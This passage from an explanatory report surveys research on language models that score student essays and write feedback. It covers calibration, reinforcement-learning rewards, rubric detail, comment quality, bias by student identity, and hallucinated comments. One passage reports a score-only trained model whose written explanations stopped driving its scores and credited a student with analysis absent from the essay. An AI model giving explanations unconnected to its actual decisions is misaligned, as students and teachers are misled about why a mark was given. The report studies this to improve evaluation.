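3. A formula adjusts the result to the scale that human markers use, based on 200 texts they have already scored.

In the second stage, the almond answer would get 2 for criterion A and 1 for criterion B. That is 3 out of a possible 4, or 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 4, three quarters of the way up is 3.25, which rounds to 3.

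The third stage corrects for a model that scores too low or too high. The formula combines the trait scores and ranks the result among the 200 marked texts. An essay that ranks at the 80th percentile receives the human score at the 80th percentile.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with other methods on ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays based on source texts. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa.

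| Model | One overall score | Separate score for each trait | AutoSCORE | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

AutoSCORE clearly beat a single overall score only with Llama-3.1-8B, so extracting the evidence first did not reliably improve scoring. RULERS did much better, but the comparison favours it because the other methods were not adjusted to marked essays. Hong and colleagues also tried the adjustment with those methods and concluded that it explains only part of the gain. A teacher who has just written a new assignment will not have the 200 marked essays that a testing body could easily supply.

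The adjustment also makes the score harder to explain. A student could recalculate the second-stage score from the checklist, but the final score also depends on a regression formula and on the marks that 200 other texts received.

### Training a model on scores and feedback together

RULERS leaves the model itself unchanged. Jin and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several responses to each essay, a program gave each response a reward, and training made responses with higher rewards more likely. When the feedback counted, the reward was:

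reward = share of feedback items passed − (size of the scoring error ÷ (0.1 × score range))

A model judge checks the feedback against a list of yes-or-no items, such as whether it quotes accurately and gives usable advice. There are 166 items across eight assignments, and each assignment has its own list. Feedback that passes 14 of the 21 items for an assignment receives 0.67. On a scale from 0 to 3, a score that is one point off subtracts 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, which is far more than perfect feedback can add. On a scale from 0 to 60, the same error subtracts only 0.17.

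Running the judge at every training step would have taken an estimated 959 hours. The researchers ran it at every thirtieth step, and at the steps in between only while the feedback was below a set standard. That came to about 5% of the steps, and training finished in 156 hours.

Rewarding the feedback made almost no difference to the scores but a large difference to the feedback. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.803 with the reward and 0.802 without it. On 240 test essays, the model trained on both scores and feedback passed 68% of the feedback items, compared with 45% for the model trained only on scores and 62% for the original model. Two evaluators preferred its feedback to the score-only model's in 96% of comparisons. The evaluators were engineers, so teachers might have judged differently, but taste alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

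Both models wrote the feedback before the score. In the score-only model, the feedback improved briefly at the start of training and then deteriorated, while the scores became accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score and later learned to predict the score directly from the essay. If they are right, a model can write an explanation before a correct score without using that explanation to produce the score. In one case, the score-only model's feedback credited a student with an analysis of family support that was not in the essay and gave no advice on how to revise.

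After training on both, the feedback on the first of the eight assignments passed the item on accurate quotation only 42% of the time, up from 37% before training. A developer who looked only at the kappa of 0.803 would miss this low pass rate.

### How detailed the rubric should be

Detailed rubrics take a long time to write, and they do not always improve scoring. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays by learners of English with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version of it or no rubric. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, either rubric was better than none, but the full rubric improved quadratic weighted kappa by less than 0.01 over the short one, if at all. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric became more detailed, because it gave higher scores, which were further from the experts' scores.

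These results apply mainly to general judgements of writing quality. The experts' ratings had only three levels (low, medium and high), so the test could not show whether a more detailed rubric helps a model choose between neighbouring marks on a finer scale. Content criteria also depend more on the rubric. A model may recognise a well-organised essay without detailed guidance, but it can't apply an economics teacher's requirement to discuss both buyers and producers unless the rubric includes it. For the almond assignment, it makes sense to spell out the required points and keep the descriptions of style short.

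Some of what teachers look for never gets into a rubric and appears only in their comments on particular passages. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026; a different Yoshida) tried to recover criteria from such comments. A language model first reads the comments and drafts a rubric. A model then uses the draft to predict what the reviewer wrote about each marked passage, and a model judge rates each prediction from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the real comment. Another model revises the rubric where the predictions went wrong, and the cycle runs ten times.

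Across nine tasks, the average match was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version. But the gains were smaller with comments from real reviewers. The match rose from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays by language learners and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals, though the second gain is within the variation between runs. The biggest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was in cybersecurity, where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric.

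The learned rubrics can still be useful as drafts. For the research proposals, the first version had five items, all about faults. The final version had nine, including one on strengths such as well-formulated limitations. A teacher could edit such a list, but would have to add whatever the comments left out, since reviewers may say little about things most students do well. The teacher would also have to assign points to each item, because the researchers tested how well the rubrics predicted comments, not scores.

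### Where the scores go wrong

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. Each version marked every essay on seven criteria under four sets of instructions, and the researchers then combined the seven marks using the course's weights. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on the study.

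The models generally gave higher marks than the human markers, but they also used a narrower range, giving weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. A second human marker might also have narrowed the range to some extent. Each essay had only one human marker, and the researchers chose essays to cover the range of marks given. When one marker gives an unusually high or low mark, a second will often give a less extreme one.

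The overall marks were often close to the human ones even when the marks for individual criteria were not, so feedback that cites criteria can mislead students even when the overall mark is right. If a model gives ten marks too many for structure and ten too few for use of evidence, and the two count equally, the errors cancel out in the overall mark. But the student will work on the evidence when the structure needs attention.

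The models were fairly consistent. When Kay and colleagues had them mark 15 of the essays five times, the marks for a given criterion typically varied by about five points out of 100. But repeated marking cannot reveal an error that occurs every time. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) tested two older versions of ChatGPT on one assignment, so its conclusion is broader than its evidence supports.

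A larger study, OpRaise, had similar results. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, researchers gave psychology essays from three universities to three of the best models available in April 2026. The models chose the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time. A Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, adds that there were 761 essays and that accuracy ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the conditions. This was true even when the models had the full marking criteria and had to explain each judgement before giving a mark. They too pulled marks towards the middle, and tended to reward longer essays, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences.

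Some models score too generously and others too strictly. Han and Zheng (2026) found that their AutoMarkGPT system generally scored higher than human raters, but Jin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, without special training, scored the ASAP essays too low. Jin and colleagues then had the models explain why an essay did not deserve the next lower score, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.446 to 0.506. When the models also had to explain why the essay did not deserve the next higher score, kappa was only 0.473. The reasons a model is told to give can therefore change the score it assigns. Asking only why an essay does not deserve a lower score would probably make a generous model less accurate.

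Matching percentiles, as RULERS does, can correct marks that are consistently too high or too close to the middle. It keeps the essays in the same order, so it cannot fix a model that ranks a long, weak essay above a short, strong one.

A good explanation can make a wrong score hard to notice. Suppose the almond assignment had a single mark out of ten and the program wrote, "You explain the switch to oat milk well, but you discuss only the shoppers' side of the tax." A teacher who checks this comment against the answer will find that it is true. But it fits a mark of 4, 5 or 6 equally well, so its accuracy is little evidence that the mark is right. 张 reports that staff and students in the OpRaise study could hardly tell the models' comments from human ones once the researchers had cut them to the same length, although the marks were often wrong.

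To check the marks, a teacher has to score some of the essays without seeing the program's scores, then compare the two sets of scores on each criterion. The sample should include some of the best and weakest essays, because a program that pulls marks towards the middle can look accurate on essays of average quality.

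## Choosing what to comment on and wording the comment

Once a program has judged every criterion, it usually has more to comment on than a student can use. The almond answer has only four sentences, yet a marker could praise the point about oat milk, ask who else bears the tax, question the claim that the tax "works" or suggest joining the short sentences. The program has to choose among these points and decide how much of the missing answer to reveal.

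### A weak comment and a strong one

A comment can contain praise, criticism, advice and questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) looks for these four parts in the feedback that seven language models wrote on student projects. It cites the education researchers Hattie and Timperley, who argued that general praise tends to backfire because it draws attention away from the work.

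Specific praise tells students which parts of an answer to keep. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) report seeing students change the correct parts of an answer after learning only that it was wrong. A comment on criterion B can help prevent this by confirming that the student has already covered the buyers' side of the tax.

Chen and colleagues wrote a rubric for judging feedback on a student's first attempt at a short answer. Raters give each comment 0, 1 or 2 points for acknowledging what is right, identifying a problem, guiding the student towards an improvement, concealing the answer and using a natural, conversational tone. Their students were learning to program, but the rubric also fits the almond answer. Here are three invented comments on criterion B:

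- **Weak:** "Good job! Your discussion of the tax could go deeper."
- **Too direct:** "You need to say that almond growers bear part of the tax too, because they can't pass all of it on to shoppers."
- **Strong:** "You explain how the tax reaches buyers: 'Shoppers will pay more for almond milk.' You haven't yet said whether anyone else bears part of it. If the price rises by less than the extra cost of growing almonds, who covers the difference?"

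| | Weak | Too direct | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Identifies a problem | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Guides the student | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conceals the answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversational tone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The weak comment would fit almost any essay about a tax, so the student can't tell what is missing. The direct comment is clear, but the student can copy the missing point into the answer without understanding it. The quotation in the strong comment shows what the student has already covered and where the missing point belongs, but the student still has to work out the economics.

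The weak and direct comments get the same total for very different reasons, so the total alone is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues came to doubt their equal weights and would now give guidance the most weight. They also considered a comment unacceptable if it scored zero on any criterion, a standard that both comments fail.

Whether to hint or explain also depends on the student. A student who doesn't know that growers sometimes absorb a cost can't answer the question in the strong comment, and needs the explanation after one or two failed attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend hints for a first attempt and more direct help later.

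### Comparing a model's comments with an instructor's

A well-worded comment can still be about the wrong point. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models raise the points that an instructor would. Its dataset contains 564 drafts by 155 students in nine university English classes, ranging from composition to creative writing, along with 8,240 comments and scores from the instructors. The instructors attached most of their comments to particular spans of text, at about ten per draft. They seldom corrected surface errors, and often responded to the ideas or the storytelling with an open question.

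To compare a model's comments with the instructor's, the researchers developed a method called UNIMATCH. It has four steps for each paragraph:

1. A language model splits both sets of comments into feedback units. "This is well-written, but try to make it more concise" contains two.
2. Another language model rates how similar each of the instructor's units is to each of the commenting model's units, on a scale from 0 to 4.
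3. An algorithm pairs the units one to one, choosing the pairs whose ratings add up to the highest possible total.
4. Software converts the total into precision, recall and F1.

The ratings take account of what a comment is about and what it says about it. These examples come from the researchers' guidelines:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Almost the same comment | "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" |
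| 3 | Same main point, but a detail differs | "Add more details about the scene" and "What did he see exactly?" |
| 2 | One important point in common, another not | Praise for the tone and praise for the characters |
| 1 | Only the general type of comment in common | A spelling correction and a complaint about repetition |
| 0 | Unrelated or contradictory | "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" |

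The formulas give partial credit for partial matches, which is why the researchers call the measures "soft":

precision = total of the matched ratings ÷ (4 × number of the model's units)

recall = total of the matched ratings ÷ (4 × number of the instructor's units)

F1 combines the two in the usual way.

Suppose an instructor makes two comments on the almond answer and a model makes three. The ratings might look like this:

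| | Model: "You cover only the buyers' side of the tax" | Model: "Say more about the growers" | Model: "Join your short sentences" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor: "Who else bears the tax?" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Instructor: "How does the switch to oat milk affect growers?" | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The best pairing matches the comment on the buyers' side with "Who else bears the tax?" and the comment on growers with the question about oat milk, for a total of 3 + 3 = 6. Swapping the matches would give 2 + 1 = 3. Precision is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, recall is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. If the model had not commented on the short sentences, precision and F1 would both have been 0.75.

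The automatic steps work about as well as people do. GPT-5-nano's splits agreed with the annotators' final version as closely as the two annotators had agreed with each other. On 120 pairs of units, two annotators' similarity ratings correlated at 0.76, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ratings correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' average.

The researchers also had a writing expert rank three model comments on each of 20 paragraphs. The expert's rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with F1, but the test was easy because the researchers had chosen comments with F1 values near 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert ranked the comments by comparing them with the instructor's, so the result shows that UNIMATCH can measure similarity to the instructor's comments but doesn't show that comments with a high F1 are good.

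### How the models scored

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues tested five models with various prompts, in 74 configurations altogether, on the 3,499 paragraphs that had at least one instructor comment. The highest F1 was 0.391, from Qwen2.5-72B on the paragraphs with exactly one instructor comment. On all the paragraphs, the highest was 0.317.

With the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.376 and a recall of 0.273. That precision means its comments earned an average of 1.5 points out of 4, which is between the score for a comment of the same general type as the instructor's and the score for a comment that shares one important point with it.

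The standard prompt asked the model for only the most important comment on each paragraph, which limited recall where the instructor had made several. But this limit explains only a small part of the low score. The published figures imply about 5,350 instructor units and 3,892 from GPT-5.1, so recall could have been as high as 0.73.

The table shows F1 on all the paragraphs for four of the models. The prompts for the first two columns of results included the assignment and its rubric.

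| Model | One comment | No limit on comments | One comment, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.316 | 0.136 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.312 | 0.179 | 0.285 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.277 | 0.159 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.113 | 0.268 |

The number of comments mattered most. Across the 74 configurations, the correlation between the number of feedback units and F1 was −0.84. This is partly because of how F1 is calculated, since an extra comment lowers precision unless it matches an instructor's comment well. Extra comments don't lower recall, but they raised it very little. Without a limit, GPT-5.1 produced 17,739 units, more than four times as many as before, and its recall rose only from 0.273 to 0.294. It wrote about five comments per paragraph and still missed most of what the instructors had said. The drafts average nearly 15 paragraphs, so a student would have received around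 70 comments.

An automated comment can be good even if it matches nothing in the instructor's feedback. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dai and colleagues in which GPT-4 often commented on aspects of a project proposal that the instructor had not mentioned. A human assessor approved 90% of these extra comments. The instructors may have noticed the same things and left them out because other points mattered more.

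Giving the models the rubric made little difference on average, and Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a well-written prompt already contains most of the guidance a rubric would add. Second, rubrics mostly address whether a draft meets the assignment's requirements. Most of these drafts did, so the instructors commented instead on how well the students had written.

The effect behind this average varied between models, however. The rubric raised F1 by almost 0.03 for GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, while Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with it. The larger models may be better at using a long set of instructions. The result is also weak evidence about assignments like the almond one, where the rubric lists the points that the answer has to make.

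A list of comment types, such as clarification, elaboration and praise, raised F1 by 0.035 when the prompt included the rubric and by 0.059 when it did not. Five examples of instructors' comments raised it by about 0.017. Limiting the number of comments had a much larger effect than either addition and takes a developer less work.

### How closely two instructors would match

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret because it compares each model with a single instructor, and another instructor might have commented on different things. If two instructors would score 0.35 against each other, the models are nearly as close to an instructor as a colleague would be, but they are far behind if two instructors would score 0.8. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues do not report a score between instructors.

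The nearest evidence comes from Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOXGLOVE*. Two writing instructors and four language models commented on each of 69 argumentative essays by students in grade 12, the last year of American high school. The researchers then checked how often two comments on the same essay concerned at least one sentence in common:

| Pair of comments | Share that overlapped |
|---|---|
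| Two instructors | 17.0% |
| An instructor and a model | 18.0% |
| Two models | 19.2% |

By this measure, the models agreed with the instructors as often as the instructors agreed with each other. But some of the overlap would have happened by chance, because some models commented on far more of the text than instructors did. GPT-5.2 highlighted 88% of the average essay and Claude Sonnet 4.5 highlighted 82%, compared with 43% for an instructor. Two comments on the same sentence can also make different points.

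The instructors and models also ranked their three most urgent comments on each essay. When two comments overlapped and both had a rank, the ranks matched in 38.5% of cases. With three ranks, chance would produce about 33%.

Experts who review research papers also differ in the points they raise. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that two human reviewers' comments on papers for the Nature journals overlapped by about 29%, and that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a reviewer's to a similar degree. This overlap is measured differently from F1 in UNIMATCH, so it cannot show what two writing instructors would score against each other, but it does make a score near 0.8 seem unlikely. Running UNIMATCH on the pairs of instructors in *FOXGLOVE* would measure their agreement directly.

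The results from the 74 configurations are also weak evidence about the best current models. In 56 of them, the model had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models either. The test was easier than real marking in one respect, because the instructor had commented on every paragraph and the models never had to identify paragraphs that needed no comment.

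### Judging comments without an instructor's version

Another approach is to rate a comment on its own merits, so that a good comment is not marked down for making a different point from the instructor's. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained three small models to do this, each to rate a different quality.

**Specificity** is how much the feedback refers to the essay. For the training data, the researchers measured it as the F1 of the share of feedback sentences that quote the essay and the share of essay sentences that the feedback quotes. In the strong comment on criterion B, one of the three sentences quotes one of the student's four, so the comment's specificity is 0.29. Feedback that quoted all four sentences and called each one "clear" would get the maximum score of 1. The measure therefore favours feedback that covers everything and undervalues comments about what is missing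 from the essay.

**Helpfulness** is whether the student gets concrete suggestions for revision. The model learned this from about 14,000 pairs of comments, each with the more usable comment marked.

**Validity** is whether the comment fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received. The validity model gets the rubric description and the comment but not the essay, so it could approve "You discuss only the producers' side of the tax" for the almond answer, which discusses only the buyers' side. Checking whether a comment is true of the student's text requires a separate step.

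For each quality, three education experts compared pairs of comments. The small models chose the same comment as the experts in 82% to 86% of cases. GPT-5.1, without special training, did so in 62% to 75% of cases with its best prompt.

Chu and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 write eight versions of each comment, and used the three models to pick the best and the worst. The experts gave the best versions an average of 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness in revision, and the worst 1.30. The gap was much smaller for alignment with the rubric, at 3.02 against 2.05. The comparison shows that the method can tell very good comments from very bad ones, but not how much better the chosen comment is than one GPT-5.1 would write on a single try.

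The rubric mattered far more in this study than in *SEFORA*. The researchers prompted GPT-5.1 without the rubric, with the rubric alone, and with both the rubric and the human score, then counted how often each prompt produced the best comment on an essay. The prompt without the rubric produced the most specific comment for only 2% of essays and the most helpful for 9%. Including both the rubric and the score worked best for specificity and validity, while the rubric alone worked best for helpfulness. Perhaps a model given the score uses more of the comment to justify it. *iRULER* (2026), which describes a revision tool that ties its feedback to a rubric, also credits the rubric with making the feedback more specific and easier to act on.

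These findings are compatible with those from *SEFORA*, because a rubric can make comments more specific and useful without making them more like those of an instructor responding to a story's characters or voice. A developer should decide which of these goals matters for the course before testing whether the rubric helps.

### People, models and the length of comments

Chen and colleagues used their five-part rubric to compare feedback from nine teaching assistants with feedback from OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. The feedback was on 90 student answers, each describing in plain English what a short piece of code does. Three of the assistants and the model commented on each answer, and three researchers scored the comments without knowing who had written them.

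The model averaged 8.50 out of 10, and the assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. Only two assistants did better than the model. The best assistant was a co-instructor with a particular interest in teaching, while the weakest typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution. About 79% of the model's comments scored at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. The assistants had written guidelines but no training, as is common in large courses, so the study compares the model with typical help rather than with good teaching.

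Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for models when commenting on essays. Two other instructors rated 105 comments from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. For comments on particular sentences, the models' comments scored higher on everything except tone. The largest gaps were in specificity (3.80 against 1.96) and in how easily a student could act on the comment (3.61 against 2.21).

But the models' comments were also more than twice as long, averaging 87 words to the instructors' 38. Liu and colleagues estimated what the ratings would have been if all the comments had been about 64 words long:

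| Quality | Models' lead | Lead after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Ease of acting on the comment | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Length alone accounted for three quarters of the variation in the specificity ratings, although the raters had instructions to ignore it. Each extra 30 words went with about one extra point. Long comments may just look thorough, or they may contain more detail, in which case adjusting for length removes part of a real advantage. These explanations cannot be separated cleanly because the models wrote most of the long comments and the instructors most of the short ones. The two raters also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36.

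Longer comments from the teaching assistants did not always score higher. The assistant who wrote the longest comments, averaging 83 words, scored 7.80, partly because the comments gave away too much of the answer. Another assistant averaged 22 words per comment and scored 8.23. The strong comment on criterion B is about 40 words long.

The models' comments on the essays were also harder to read. By a standard readability formula, the instructors' comments were at the level of grade 8 or 9 and the models' were beyond grade 14, which is university level, although the students who wrote the essays were in grade 12. The instructors asked 0.85 questions per 100 words, and the models overall asked 0.23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the instructors at 0.62, while the other three models asked hardly any. A developer can prompt for short comments, plain words and a question, and then check the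 comments for all three.

It is risky to use a language model to judge human comments against a model's. When Chen and colleagues had o1 score the same comments as the researchers, o1 rated its own comments higher than the researchers did and the assistants' comments lower. In *MAGIC* (2025), o4-mini chose between comments written by a person and by a model. Its choices barely agreed with the human verdict (kappa of 0.14), while two people agreed with each other much more closely (0.58). That test used only 12 pairs of comments, but the researchers also concluded that model judges favour feedback written by models. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem, because models tend to prefer text similar to what they would write.

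People agree more about what a comment addresses than about how good it is. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), annotators who classified comments reached a kappa of 0.68. A school checking a feedback tool could therefore start by counting how many comments address each topic and comparing the counts with what teachers want to emphasise.

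### When comments change with the student's identity

A comment should depend on the student's work, but models' comments also change with how the prompt describes the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and left the essay unchanged. The 12 descriptions covered race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disability and whether the student was still learning English.

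The researchers looked for words that appeared more often with one student description than with another, then read the comments that contained them. When the prompt gave the student's race, a learning disability or English-learner status, the models often gave more praise and less substantial criticism. Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* describes the same pattern for girls. Tan and colleagues cite research in which white teachers also gave minority students more praise and less criticism, for fear of seeming racist.

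Praise in place of needed criticism harms students. If a program praises the point about oat milk but does not mention the producers' share of the tax, the student loses the chance to earn the second point and will probably not know it.

The evidence is stronger for some descriptions of students than for others. When Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the two essay topics, 63% to 72% of the most distinctive words were the same for achievement, motivation and learning needs. For race and gender, 24% to 38% were the same, though many of the other words were near-synonyms. The method compares vocabulary across hundreds of comments, so it cannot show how much worse any one student's feedback was. All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

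Du and Borchers (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, also tested for gender bias with 600 student essays. They either swapped gendered words within the essay or stated the student's gender in the prompt. Stating the gender changed the comments from only the GPT and Llama models. Comments tended to leave more choices to the student under male cues and to be more controlling under female cues.

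The simplest precaution is to leave personal details out of the prompt unless the teacher has a reason to include them. Removing names also helps, because names associated with a race or gender changed the comments in Tan and colleagues' study, though less strongly and less consistently than explicit descriptions did. These steps do not completely solve the problem, since models can sometimes infer a student's identity from the essay. A school can test its tool by submitting the same essays with different descriptions of the student and counting how many of the unmet criteria each set of comments mentions.

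## Checking that a comment is true of the student's text

A checker can confirm that a student wrote "Farmers will use less water" by matching the quotation, but a match isn't enough to establish whether those words show that producers bear part of a tax. For that, the checker has to compare the comment's claim with what the student's text means.

### Does the comment follow from the text?

Researchers call this relation entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) if a reader who accepts the text must also accept the statement. For feedback, the premise is the student's text and the hypothesis is a claim from the comment. The check covers only what the student wrote, so "You say that the tax works" is true of the almond answer even if the tax would fail in practice.

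The check has three possible results:

| Claim in the comment | Relation to the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You say that some shoppers will switch to oat milk" | Sentence 3 entails it | Faithful to the text |
| "You argue that the tax will fail" | Sentence 4 contradicts it | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "You read several articles about almonds" | Neither | Extrinsic hallucination |

Most comments contain several claims, so the checker should split each comment into separate claims before checking it. For example, "You explain that shoppers pay more and growers earn less" is half true of the almond answer, so a single verdict would either accept the false claim or reject the true one.

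The result also depends on which text serves as the premise. Suppose a comment says, "You point out that some shoppers will switch to oat milk: 'A water tax makes almonds cost more to grow.'" The student's whole answer entails the claim but the quoted sentence doesn't, so the comment is true but its quotation will puzzle a student who looks at it. If a quotation leaves out a "not", the quoted words can entail something that the full sentence denies. Testing each claim twice is safest, once against the whole text and once against the quoted span together with the sentences around it.

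Comparing a comment with the rubric cannot replace either test, so a false comment can pass Chu and colleagues' validity measure.

### Omissions, general praise and advice

A checker can confirm "You mention oat milk" by finding one sentence, but it has to go through the entire text to confirm "You never mention the producers". This is easy with four sentences and much harder with a long report, especially if the program saves time by retrieving only the few passages that look most relevant. If the search misses a passage that mentions the producers, the false comment passes the check.

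A practical way to check a comment that says something is missing is to search the student's text for it. To test "You haven't said that producers bear part of the tax", the checker looks for any passage that entails "Producers bear part of the tax". If it finds one, the comment is false, and a teacher can quickly confirm this by reading the passage. If it finds none, the comment stands, but its reliability depends on how thorough the search was. A search for the word "producers", for example, would miss a student's statement that almond farms "will make less on every litre".

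General praise has the same problem. "All your citations are correctly formatted" is false if a single citation is wrong, so the checker has to look at every one.

Claims that a student left something out need particular attention because language models make so many of them. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), which compares feedback from university instructors and language models, describes the models' feedback as mainly a checklist of what an answer did or didn't mention. The instructors pointed out conceptual errors in 15% of their feedback, compared with 5% to 7% for the models.

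Long texts add to the difficulty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers. One of the three weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms was losing track of content across long papers and their supplementary files. A model that loses track of a passage can easily report it as missing.

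An entailment check can't test advice such as "Add an example" directly, because advice is neither true nor false. But advice can presuppose something false. "Explain why some shoppers will switch to oat milk" presupposes that the answer gives no reason, but sentence 3 gives one. Similarly, the question "Why do you think growers pay nothing?" attributes to the student an opinion that the answer doesn't contain. The checker should write out what the advice or question presupposes and test that, although this won't show whether the advice is good.

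### A quarter of the feedback on project reports

Jia and colleagues applied these ideas to reports from a graduate software course. They had 484 reports, averaging 704 words, each with the instructor's feedback. They built two feedback systems. For one, they fine-tuned BART, an early language model, by training it further on 434 of the reports and the instructor's feedback. For the other, they gave GPT-4 a prompt with five examples. Two annotators then judged the systems' feedback on reports that had not been used to fine-tune BART.

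| System | Intrinsic hallucinations | Extrinsic hallucinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

In one intrinsic case, GPT-4 generated a suggestion to add a table of contents to a report that already had one. In an extrinsic case, the feedback included a criticism that the screenshots were "not very large", although the system had received only text.

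In one comment, the system asked for the code in a larger font, and the code in the report was small. The annotators counted this comment as extrinsic because the system could not have learned the font size from the text. They also counted some irrelevant advice as extrinsic, such as a suggestion to provide mock-ups of the changes. The totals therefore don't measure how often the system made false statements.

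However, GPT-4 tended to start its feedback by summarising the report. Jia and colleagues note that these summaries were accurate but did not help students, and that they may have made the hallucination rate look lower than it was for the rest of the feedback. For example, if accurate summary made up a fifth of the sentences, the rate for the rest would be about 29%.

A student receives a whole comment, so the chance that it contains at least one hallucination matters more than the rate per sentence. If 23.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, a five-sentence comment has a 74% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.765⁵).

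Errors are probably not independent. If a model misses a test plan, its comment may say that the plan is missing, followed by a request to describe the tests. When errors cluster like this, fewer comments contain one. If some comments were wrong in every sentence and the rest had no errors, only 23.5% of comments would be affected. If instead two of the five sentences are summaries that are always accurate, and the errors all fall on the other three, the chance of at least one error rises slightly, to 77%.

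### Early programs for catching the errors

Jia and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the hallucinations. They used BART to generate five sets of feedback on 50 reports, 1,430 sentences in total, and people labelled each sentence as hallucinated or not. Two annotators agreed well (kappa of 0.69), and about 29% of the sentences contained a hallucination.

One detector was a natural language inference (NLI) model, a program trained to judge whether one text entails another. It took the student's report as the premise and a single sentence of feedback as the hypothesis. The other was GPT-3.5 with a prompt. The researchers tested both before and after training them on some of the human labels. Macro-F1, in the last column, is the unweighted average of the other two figures.

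| Detector | F1, sound sentences | F1, hallucinated sentences | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.768 | 0.394 | 0.581 |
| NLI model, trained on labels | 0.854 | 0.540 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.488 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on labels | 0.869 | 0.572 | 0.721 |

Even the best detector, with a macro-F1 of 0.721, was weak at finding hallucinated sentences. If its precision and recall on those sentences were both about 0.57, it missed about 43% of them, and about 43% of its warnings were false alarms. Flagging every sentence would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.29, for an F1 of about 0.45. The untrained NLI model scored lower than that, and untrained GPT-3.5 scored only slightly higher.

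Jia and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was reliable enough for practical use. All these models are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The gain from training on human labels is more useful, because it shows that the detectors had not been applying the annotators' standard.

### Later counts, and who did the counting

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. GPT-4 received each task, the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. It wrote 2,389 comments to 70 students, and 167 of them (7.0%) contained an error, an average of more than two per student.

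Feedback on wrong answers contained errors in about 11% of cases, compared with under 3% for correct answers, so the students who most needed help were the most likely to be misled.

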